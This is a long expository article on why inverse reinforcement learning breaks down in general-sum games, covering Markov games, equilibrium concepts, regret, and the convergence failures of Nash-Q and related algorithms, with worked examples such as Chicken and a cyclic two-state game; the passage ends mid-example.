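# Why inverse reinforcement learning fails in general games, and the game-theoretic alternatives

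## Inferring rewards from behaviour, in one-agent problems and in games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Engineers use it to train robots from human demonstrations when a good reward function is hard to write by hand, and scientists use it to model the motives of people and animals. Economists study a closely related problem called revealed preference.

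Most IRL methods assume a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. This assumption fails for drivers in traffic and bidders at an auction, because what happens to each of them depends on what the others do, and the others have their own aims. Game theory is the usual tool for such situations, and using it to infer rewards is called multi-agent IRL or inverse game theory.

### One agent: the decision problem and its inverse

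The standard model of a one-agent problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one received now. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

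A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action, π(a | s). Its value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The Q-function answers a slightly different question, namely how much the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

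An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q in every state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and all its optimal policies share the same value function. Games lack this property, which has large consequences for inference. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears throughout the theorems and is roughly the number of steps over which the agent's choices matter. It equals the total discounted value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

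Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem in this setting. An observer knows everything about the MDP except the reward function, and sees the agent's policy or a sample of its behaviour. The observer assumes that the behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward function that makes it so. Ng and Russell found that far too many reward functions qualify. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, makes all behaviour optimal, because every action is then as good as every other. If a non-constant reward function explains the behaviour, so does the same function multiplied by ten.

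Suppose a walker always takes the left of two paths. An observer who assumes the walker is optimal learns only that the left path carries at least as much reward as the right. The rewards might be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, or equal. Watching for longer does not resolve this ambiguity, which remains even when the observer knows the whole policy exactly. How much it matters depends on how the reward function will be used. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) characterised the ambiguity for the common models of behaviour and concluded that it is usually harmless, but too great to guarantee that an inferred reward function will transfer to a new environment.

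### Two ways to choose among the explanations

Ng and Russell's own remedy was to prefer the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the method maximises, over all reward functions that make the observed policy optimal,

Σₛ [ Q(s, π(s)) − maxₐ Q(s, a) ] − (a penalty for large rewards),

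where the maximum runs over the actions the agent did not take. The zero function has no margin at all, so it loses to any function that separates the chosen actions from the rest. Linear programming solves the problem efficiently. But nothing in the agent's behaviour says that its motives were clear-cut, and Arora and Doshi note that margin methods build a bias into the result. They also fit people badly, because real demonstrations contain mistakes, and there may be no reward function under which a flawed demonstration is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

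Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the demand for optimality. They describe each path through the MDP by its features (for a road journey, miles of motorway, number of left turns and so on) and look for a probability distribution over paths that reproduces the average features of the observed ones. Many distributions do. They take the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most random one, on the grounds that it adds no preference the data do not call for. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer has a simple form:

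P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Here R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. If the left path has one unit more reward than the right, a walker choosing between them goes left about 73% of the time.

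Under this rule, a 73–27 split implies a difference in reward of 1, whereas assuming optimality gave only the sign of the difference. The zero reward function no longer explains all behaviour, because it predicts that the walker picks at random. The data still don't fully determine the rewards, since adding the same amount to both paths leaves the predictions unchanged.

Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula above is only an approximation, and later work uses a version that applies state by state, the maximum causal entropy rule:

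π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α) / Σₐ′ exp(Q_soft(s, a′) / α)

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · α log Σₐ′ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α)

The number α sets the noise. Near zero the agent is almost optimal, and as α grows its choices become close to uniformly random. Only the ratio of reward to α affects behaviour, so the observer has to know or assume α to learn the scale of the rewards. A simpler rule, Boltzmann rationality, replaces Q_soft with the ordinary optimal Q-function. The two rules can give different probabilities, as in Ziebart and colleagues' example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann rule gives one half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, only because of where the roads fork.

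### Several agents: Markov games

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is an MDP with several players. Each player i has its own actions and reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and both the rewards and the transitions depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all players' actions. A Markov game with one player is an ordinary MDP, and one with a single state and a single step is a payoff table. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model into machine learning for the two-player zero-sum case, in which the two rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game the rewards can add up to anything, so the players' interests may conflict, coincide or do some of both.

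In a game, "the best policy" has no meaning until one says what the other players are doing. Game theorists therefore replace optimality with a solution concept, a rule for which joint behaviour counts as rational. The most common is Nash equilibrium. Write πᵢ for player i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Vᵢ for player i's value averaged over starting states. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

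Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

No player gains by deviating alone. The game of Chicken, which Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used as a test case, shows how to check. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each either swerves or goes straight. The first number in each cell is driver 1's reward and the second is driver 2's. (The matrix in their paper has the two mixed cells the wrong way round. This one follows their description in words.)

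| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither driver can raise their own payoff by changing only their own action. In the top right cell, driver 1 would fall from −1 to −10 by going straight, and driver 2 would fall from +1 to 0 by swerving, so the cell is an equilibrium. By symmetry, so is the bottom left. The top left is not an equilibrium, because either driver could go from 0 to +1 by going straight. The crash is not one either, because either driver could go from −10 to −1 by swerving.

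In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If driver 2 goes straight with probability p, driver 1 expects −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p from going straight. These payoffs are equal when p = 0.1. If both drivers go straight with this probability, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each expects −0.1.

When a joint policy is not an equilibrium, one can ask how far off it is. The Nash gap is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

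NashGap(π) = maxᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken it is 1 when both drivers swerve and 9 when they crash. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) proposed it as the measure for multi-agent IRL in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because comparing values, as one-agent IRL does, no longer works. Optimal policies in an MDP all have the same value, but equilibria of one game can have different values. In Chicken, driver 1 gets −1, +1 or −0.1 depending on which of the three equilibria the drivers play.

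Correlated equilibrium is a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. For example, a traffic light could toss a fair coin to decide which driver to tell to go straight and which to swerve. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is going straight, so swerving gives −1 and going straight gives −10. A driver told to go straight gets +1 by obeying and 0 by swerving. Both therefore obey, and each averages 0, better than the −0.1 of the random equilibrium. In general, a distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having seen its own recommended action, expects to gain by taking a different one. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but the traffic light's pattern is not a Nash equilibrium because two drivers who randomise independently cannot produce it. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams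 and Beling, 2018) notes that linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium quickly, while finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general. Other solution concepts allow for error, such as quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

Lin and colleagues also hold that the observer must know the solution concept in advance, since the players' actions do not reveal it. The solution concept serves the same purpose as the assumption of optimality in one-agent problems.

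### The assumption that games break

One-agent IRL assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules, such as gravity or the layout of roads, that do not depend on the agent's policy or goals. An MDP can include other agents only as part of this environment, so they are, in Littman's words, "fixed in their behavior".

In Chicken, two drivers with the same preferences can behave differently. At the equilibrium in the top right cell, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, each doing the best it can against the other. At the opposite equilibrium they swap actions, although every reward is unchanged. An observer who took each driver's surroundings as given would wrongly conclude from the first equilibrium that driver 1 likes swerving and driver 2 likes going straight. Each driver's action depends on its own rewards and on what it expects the other to do, and the other's action depends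 on its rewards and expectations in turn.

The assumption is sometimes close enough to true. Lin and colleagues compare two kinds of financial market. In a market with many traders, their separate actions largely cancel out, so any one of them can reasonably treat the rest as a random process. In a market dominated by a few large traders, each has to consider how the others will respond, so an MDP is the wrong model. Even in a small game, if all the other players keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary one-agent problem, the induced MDP. Inference can go wrong when those policies change or the observer is mistaken about them. Even small mistakes may matter. Skalse's results show that in the one-agent setting, a slight error about the transition function can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards, and in a game, the other players' policies are part of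 the transition function each player faces.

### Predicting, copying, and recovering rewards that transfer

Researchers use IRL for three different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Ziebart and colleagues built their method to predict what an agent will do next in conditions like those already observed. They fitted it to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested it on 7,403 other trips. Given the start and destination, the predicted route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% when the prediction was always the fastest route. A reward function can predict routes well without being the driver's own, as long as it favours the same routes on the same streets.

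The goal of copying is a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's. Here too, the method can succeed even if the inferred reward function is wrong. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are. Behavioural cloning skips rewards and fits a policy directly to the recorded actions.

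*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang et al., 2024) distinguishes two goals for copying several agents. The easier goal is to give each player the same value as the experts had. The harder one is to leave no player with a reason to deviate, which means a small Nash gap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that a copy can fail at the harder goal even if it takes every joint action in every state exactly as often as the experts do. The Nash gap of such a copy can grow in proportion to the effective horizon, which is as fast as a Nash gap can grow. This happens because experts at equilibrium may never enter some states, so the data don't show how they would act there. A player who deviates can steer the game into those states, where the copy's behaviour is arbitrary. If the experts visit every state, an exact copy is an equilibrium.

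Matching how often play visits each state, while ignoring the actions, is not enough. Bergerault and colleagues built a three-state cooperative game in which the copy visits each state with the same frequency as the expert policy, but the second player's value is (2/3)/(1 − γ) under the expert policy and −1/(1 − γ) under the copy. With γ at 0.9, these values are about 6.7 and −10.

The third job is to recover rewards that still hold when the opponents change, which anyone who wants to know what a player is after needs. Fu and colleagues tested this directly in a simulated sealed-bid auction with four bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They learned from the bidding, then made the other three bidders value the item less and measured how well bidder 1 did in the new auction. A bidder that knew its true rewards earned 0.464 on average. One that kept the strategy copied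 from the first auction earned 0.386, and one guided by a reward function that a neural network had learned from that auction earned 0.366. Both had done fairly well before the change (0.208 and 0.223, against 0.257 for the fully informed bidder). The copied strategy's results varied a lot between runs, so its small lead after the change means little, but inferring rewards in this way clearly brought no advantage over copying.

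A third method earned 0.458, almost as much as with full knowledge. It had the auction's payoff rule built in and estimated a single number, the item's value to the bidder, so the true reward function was the only one of that form that could fit the behaviour. Few games have that much known structure. Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same player against different opponents as the natural alternative, though they did not try it in this experiment.

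They also propose a formal standard for the third job, called player-agnostic rationality. It requires that, whatever the opponents do, the most a player could get under the inferred rewards is close to the most it could get under the true ones. This definition is too weak, because swapping the labels on a player's own actions leaves the maximum unchanged against every opponent but makes the recommended action wrong. A stricter standard would require the best responses themselves to match.

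## Why reinforcement learning's guarantees fail when opponents respond

IRL infers rewards from behaviour, so it depends on knowing how an agent with given rewards would behave. For one agent in an MDP, we can predict this behaviour from reinforcement learning, because several simple algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Games have no comparable guarantee. Players who know their own rewards exactly may reach one of several equilibria, cycle forever, or settle on something that is not an equilibrium, depending on the game and on how they learn.

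### What the convergence proof needs

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is the standard single-agent algorithm. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), starting from arbitrary numbers. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets. The agent does not need to know the transition probabilities. As Littman explains, each next state s′ occurs with probability P(s′ | s, a), so averaging over many visits gives each next state the right weight. The table converges to the optimal Q-function if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces η slowly enough.

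The proof shows that each round of updates shrinks the table's errors. If every entry is within 10 of its correct value, the largest entry for the next state is also within 10 of the correct maximum, and the target multiplies that entry by γ. With γ at 0.9, the average target is therefore off by at most 9. The next round lowers this bound to 8.1, and further rounds bring it towards zero. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. The argument works only if one correct table exists and stays the same from round to round.

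Other players can leave this intact. If they all follow fixed policies π₋ᵢ, player i faces the induced MDP, with transition probabilities

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. Rewards average out in the same way. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes that player i then always has a best response, which ordinary Q-functions describe. But π₋ᵢ sits inside the formula. When the others change their policies, the correct table changes too. In Chicken, going straight earns +1 against a driver who always swerves and −10 against one who never does. If the other driver is also learning, the agent's older experience describes a driver who no longer exists, and the agent's own past behaviour is part of the reason.

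This problem is called non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, likewise argues that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct while their policies are fixed, but not during a training run in which all players change at once.

One remedy is to keep the other players' policies nearly fixed while each player learns. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) have each player run Q-learning on a fast timescale and change its policy on a slow one. They prove convergence to the best joint policy when all players have the same interests. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents learning rules in which players update their estimates of future rewards more slowly than their strategies. These rules converge in zero-sum games without coordination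 between the players. Neither guarantee covers general-sum games.

### Why a predictable player loses

Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Q-learning looks for such a policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices a deterministic policy wins every round.

The best guarantee comes from randomising. Let a player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities p_R, p_P and p_S, and let a win count +1 and a loss −1. To be sure of averaging at least v whatever the opponent does, the player needs

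p_P − p_S ≥ v (against rock)
p_S − p_R ≥ v (against paper)
p_R − p_P ≥ v (against scissors)

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 3v, so no policy can guarantee more than zero. A policy can guarantee zero only if all three probabilities are equal.

Littman measured how much predictability hurts a player in a simplified football game on a four-by-five grid. Both players choose a move at the same time, and a player who walks into the other loses the ball, so a defender who can predict the attacker can block every attack. Littman trained two policies by Q-learning for a million steps each, one against a random mover and one against another Q-learner. Both beat a random opponent in more than 99% of completed games. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The two policies won none of their games against these challengers, out of about 5,500 and 1,200. Two policies trained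 with a game-theoretic algorithm, minimax-Q, won 35% and 37.5% of games against their own challengers. In theory they should have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to unfinished training.

Modelling the opponent does not by itself solve the problem. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, a player counts the opponent's past moves and best-responds to their frequencies. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give the example of an opponent who has played rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper. The estimated frequencies are 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, so the best response is paper, with an expected payoff of 0.2. An opponent who knows the rule can predict this choice and play scissors.

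When both players in a zero-sum game use fictitious play, their long-run action frequencies approach an equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a general-sum game, with three actions per player, in which they do not. Many theorists had for some years expected convergence to hold generally, which would have explained why real players should end up at Nash equilibria. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes Shapley's game as similar to rock-paper-scissors, except that its only equilibrium is unstable under fictitious play.

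Equilibrium play does not exploit predictable opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time averages zero against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock and whom paper would beat every time. Shoham and colleagues point out that this strategy would not win a tournament. The winner of a 2005 championship in Toronto with 495 entrants claimed to have read the other players' minds. People who think they can predict their opponents have good reason to leave the equilibrium, and an observer who assumes equilibrium play will misinterpret their behavior.

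### What randomising guarantees, and what regret leaves out

Research on adversarial bandits asks how well a player can do without any assumption about how the opponent behaves. The player repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. The usual yardstick is external regret, which compares the player's total with that of the best single action in hindsight:

external regret = maxₐ Σₜ R(a, oₜ) − Σₜ R(aₜ, oₜ)

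Here aₜ and oₜ are the player's and the opponent's moves in round t. A learner is no-regret if its external regret per round goes to zero against every opponent.

No deterministic rule can achieve this. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the rule can win all T rounds, giving the player a total payoff of −T. Against any sequence of opposing moves, the total payoffs from always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to zero, so the best of them is at least zero. The player's regret is therefore at least T.

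Randomised rules succeed because the opponent has to move before seeing the learner's random choice. The best-known is Exp3, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire. It increases an action's probability exponentially with an estimate of the total reward the action would have earned. The estimate divides each observed reward by the probability of picking that action, which corrects for trying some actions less often than others. With K actions, expected regret after T rounds is of the order of √(T K log K), so regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T.

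If every player in a repeated game is a no-regret learner, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions from which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommended action. Correlated equilibrium also requires that no player gain by deviating after hearing the recommendation. Garrido-Merchán observes that writers often confuse the two. Shoham and colleagues credit regret matching, a no-regret rule, with reaching correlated equilibria, but the version they give controls only external regret, so it guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria. Some inverse methods infer rewards from the no-regret property alone.

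Calculating external regret means changing the player's moves while holding the opponent's fixed, but an opponent who reacts would have moved differently. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. If the row player keeps choosing Down, however, an attentive column player settles on Left, and the row player gets 2 per round. The row player's external regret is zero, since Up against Left would have given only 1. Repeating Up would have taught the column player to choose Right and given the row player 3 per round. Yet this better strategy has positive external regret, because Down against Right would have given 4. For the same reason, a no-regret learner in the repeated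 Prisoner's Dilemma always defects, even against an opponent who would have cooperated in return.

In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which lets the opponent's moves change along with the player's:

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ R(a, oₜ(a, …, a)) − Σₜ R(aₜ, oₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))

In this formula, oₜ(…) is the opponent's move after the given history. A row player who always plays Down has a policy regret of about 1 per round.

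Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. An opponent might, for example, be permanently generous or hostile depending on the player's first move, which the player cannot undo after learning its effect. If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, low policy regret is possible. The player repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than m and treats the block as a single round of a bandit problem. With blocks of length B, the bandit algorithm's regret is of the order of √(TB), and the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, add up to mT/B more regret. Blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds balance the two terms, and policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Average policy regret still goes to zero, but more slowly than average external regret.

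### Replacing the maximum with an equilibrium

Bandit algorithms deal with a single repeated decision. For Markov games with many states, researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s tried to repair Q-learning itself. They gave each player a table over joint actions, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), so that the entries no longer average over what the others happen to do. The table entries for one state then form a payoff table, called the stage game. The new update is

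Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − η) Qᵢ(s, a) + η [ rᵢ + γ Vᵢ(s′) ],

where a is now the joint action and Vᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in some solution of the stage game at s′. Hu, Gao and An (2014), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning With Unshared Value Functions*, show that the main algorithms share this form and differ in which solution they use.

**Minimax-Q** is Littman's version for two-player zero-sum games. It uses the best average payoff the player can guarantee against the worst possible reply o:

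V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

In the football experiment, this rule produced the policies that could compete with a challenger. It converges to the correct Q-values in every two-player zero-sum game, under the same conditions on exploration and learning rates as ordinary Q-learning. The proof for ordinary Q-learning carries over because changing every entry of a payoff table by at most δ changes its minimax payoff by at most δ. However, the rule requires solving a linear program at every step.

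Planning for the worst case is a mistake outside zero-sum games. In Chicken, a driver who does so always swerves, because the worst payoff from swerving is −1 and the worst from driving straight is −10. Two such drivers both swerve, which is not an equilibrium because either would do better by driving straight.

**Nash-Q** was Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's attempt to cover general-sum games. It uses player i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game:

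Vᵢ(s) = Nashᵢ( Q₁(s, ·), …, Qₙ(s, ·) )

To compute the equilibrium, each Nash-Q learner has to maintain a Q-table for every player. It must therefore observe every player's rewards, which are what IRL is used to infer.

Hu and Wellman's 1998 convergence proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction. In 2000, Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to the lemma and stronger assumptions under which it holds. The lemma can fail in Chicken because the game's equilibria give driver 1 very different payoffs. Two almost identical tables can produce numbers that differ by 2 if the algorithm picks a different equilibrium for each.

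The repaired proof requires every stage game that arises during learning to have either a joint action that gives every player their best possible outcome or a saddle point, which is an equilibrium at which no player is hurt if the others deviate. The game of Chicken has neither. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) say in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy this condition throughout learning, and that it is hard to check in advance whether it will.

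The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested the algorithm on two small grid games whose stage games violated the condition. Learning always converged in the game with a single equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Players were still more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash Q-learning than with ordinary Q-learning.

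**Friend-or-foe Q**, from Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoids the jumps by having the learner classify the other player beforehand. Against a foe it uses the minimax formula. With a friend it uses

V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂),

which amounts to expecting the other player to do whatever suits the learner best. Both formulas keep small errors small, so the table always converges. Whether the result is an equilibrium depends on whether the classification fits the game. In Chicken, two drivers who regard each other as friends both go straight and crash.

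Even when players have identical payoffs, maximizing over joint actions may not settle which action each should take. If two drivers only want to pass on the same side of the road, keeping left and keeping right are equally good, so two learners with perfect Q-tables may still choose different sides. Garrido-Merchán notes that a common-payoff game is an MDP for a central planner who chooses the joint action, but not for players who choose separately. Shoham and colleagues similarly object that when there are several optimal equilibria, players using Nash-Q need an outside source to tell them which one to play, and that it is unclear why they would then need to learn.

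**Correlated-Q** replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one. If σₛ is the chosen distribution over joint actions in state s, then

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ σₛ(a) Qᵢ(s, a)

A linear program finds σₛ, and a selection rule picks among the many candidates. The utilitarian rule, for example, maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, and the egalitarian rule maximises the smallest payoff. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found that the algorithm learned correlated equilibria on standard test games, but they proved convergence only for certain variants in zero-sum and common-interest games. Shoham and colleagues doubt that real players would have the signal that a correlated equilibrium requires. Lin and colleagues later based inverse methods on several equilibria from this family.

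### A game in which the Q-values do not determine the policy

All these algorithms learn Q-values and derive the players' policies from them. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that in some general-sum games the policies can't be derived from Q-values, even perfect ones.

Their example has two states and two players. Player 1 chooses in state 1, and player 2 chooses in state 2. The player choosing can either keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other state. Both players know the current state and what each action will do. The discount factor γ is 3/4.

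| | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Q₁ at equilibrium | Q₂ at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1: player 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **State 1: player 1 sends** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **State 2: player 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| **State 2: player 2 sends** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always keeps. Player 1 then earns a total of 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 by keeping and 9 by sending, which pays 3 per step from the next step on, so player 1 sends. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 earns 4 by keeping and about 5.1 by sending, so player 2 sends. If player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, which is the policy we first assumed for player 2.

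In the only stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the policies do not change over time, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player's probability makes the other player indifferent between actions, so the other player's rewards determine it.

The Q-values don't determine those probabilities. In state 1, player 1's Q-values for both actions are 4, which is compatible with sending with any probability. Such a tie is harmless in an MDP because the agent does equally well with either action, but here player 2's future rewards depend on which one player 1 chooses.

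Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type with a random equilibrium, there is another game with different rewards and a different equilibrium but identical Q-values. In the example, we can construct one by giving each player an extra 0.25 whenever that player sends and whenever the other player keeps. All eight Q-values in the table stay the same, but in the new equilibrium each player sends with probability 1/2. Any rule that derives policies from Q-values alone will therefore be wrong for at least one of the two games.

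In an MDP, the optimal Q-function and the transition probabilities together determine the rewards, because the value of each state is its largest Q-value. These two games have the same Q-functions but different rewards, so their rewards can't be inferred this way.

Zinkevich and colleagues mention that storing the value functions as well as the Q-values might solve this problem. In the original game, player 1's value in state 2 is 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability q, this value must equal 3q + 7(1 − q), which gives q = 5/12. They knew of no algorithm that worked this way and did not develop one.

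Zinkevich and colleagues also studied value iteration, which applies the Q-learning target to every state at once, using known rewards and transitions. In the example, it never converges when started from zero. After a few iterations, the choices repeat in a cycle of five: both players keep, both keep again, only player 1 sends, both send, only player 2 sends. In reverse order, this sequence is an equilibrium, which they call cyclic. The players change policy by a shared clock, and neither gains by deviating. Both do better than in the stationary equilibrium, averaging 1.8 and 1.2 per step rather than about 1.2 and 1.1.

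An observer who did not know about the clock would wrongly conclude that player 2 is irrational or has different rewards. Once the cycle is under way, player 1 sends at every visit to state 1, and player 2 keeps three times before sending. Pooled over time, player 2 seems to send a quarter of the time against an opponent who always sends, even though sending every time would earn a higher reward.

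Such games are uncommon among small random games, but not extremely rare. Zinkevich and colleagues generated thousands of turn-taking games with two to five states, and in some settings up to 5% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Failures were more frequent when players moved simultaneously. In 26% of the largest games with three actions, none of the eight variants tested converged to a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

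### What current theory guarantees

A later paper, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), explains why stationary equilibria caused so much trouble. It proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an efficient method for doing this would also yield one for finding Nash equilibria. This holds even with only two players who take turns, as in the example above. In a one-shot game, by contrast, a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly.

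The difficulty largely disappears if policies may depend on time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines general-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps and policies that depend on the current state and the step number. If the rules are known, one can work backwards from the last step, where each state is a one-shot game and a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for it. Adding the equilibrium's payoffs to the rewards one step earlier gives a new set of one-shot games, which are solved the same way, and so on back to the first step. This procedure doesn't need to converge, so the chosen equilibrium can jump from one step to the next without causing problems.

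A discounted game that never ends can be cut off at a distant step with little loss. If γ is 3/4, all rewards after step 40 are together worth less than a ten-thousandth of the largest one-step reward. Value iteration did much the same in the two-state game, so its output made sense as a cycle but not as a fixed policy. If the players share a source of random numbers, the 2022 paper's algorithm learns a time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium from play without knowing the rules, using computing time and data that grow only polynomially.

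Learning is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in general games. Garrido-Merchán reviews theorems that rule out convergence to one for broad classes of uncoupled learning rules, in which no player's rule depends on the others' rewards. Real players who don't know each other's aims must use such rules.

The no-regret guarantee for repeated games also does not fully extend to Markov games. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) proves that, unless PPAD-hard problems have efficient solutions, no efficient algorithm can give every player no regret when all of them run it independently. Regret here is measured against policies that may depend on the whole history of play. The result holds even when there are only a few players and they know the rules.

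## What goes wrong when other players are treated as part of the environment

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's payoffs are the negatives of Row's.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row plays tails** | −1 | 1 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match, so both have to randomise. If Row plays heads with probability p, Row averages 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 when Column plays heads and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p when Column plays tails. Column will randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 1/3. By the same calculation, Column plays heads a third of the time, and heads and tails then each earn Row 1/3 on average.

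Now let an observer apply maximum entropy IRL to Row alone, with the noise level α set to 1. Under that rule, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is the exponential of the difference in their rewards, so

R(heads) − R(tails) = log( (1/3) / (2/3) ) = log(1/2) ≈ −0.69

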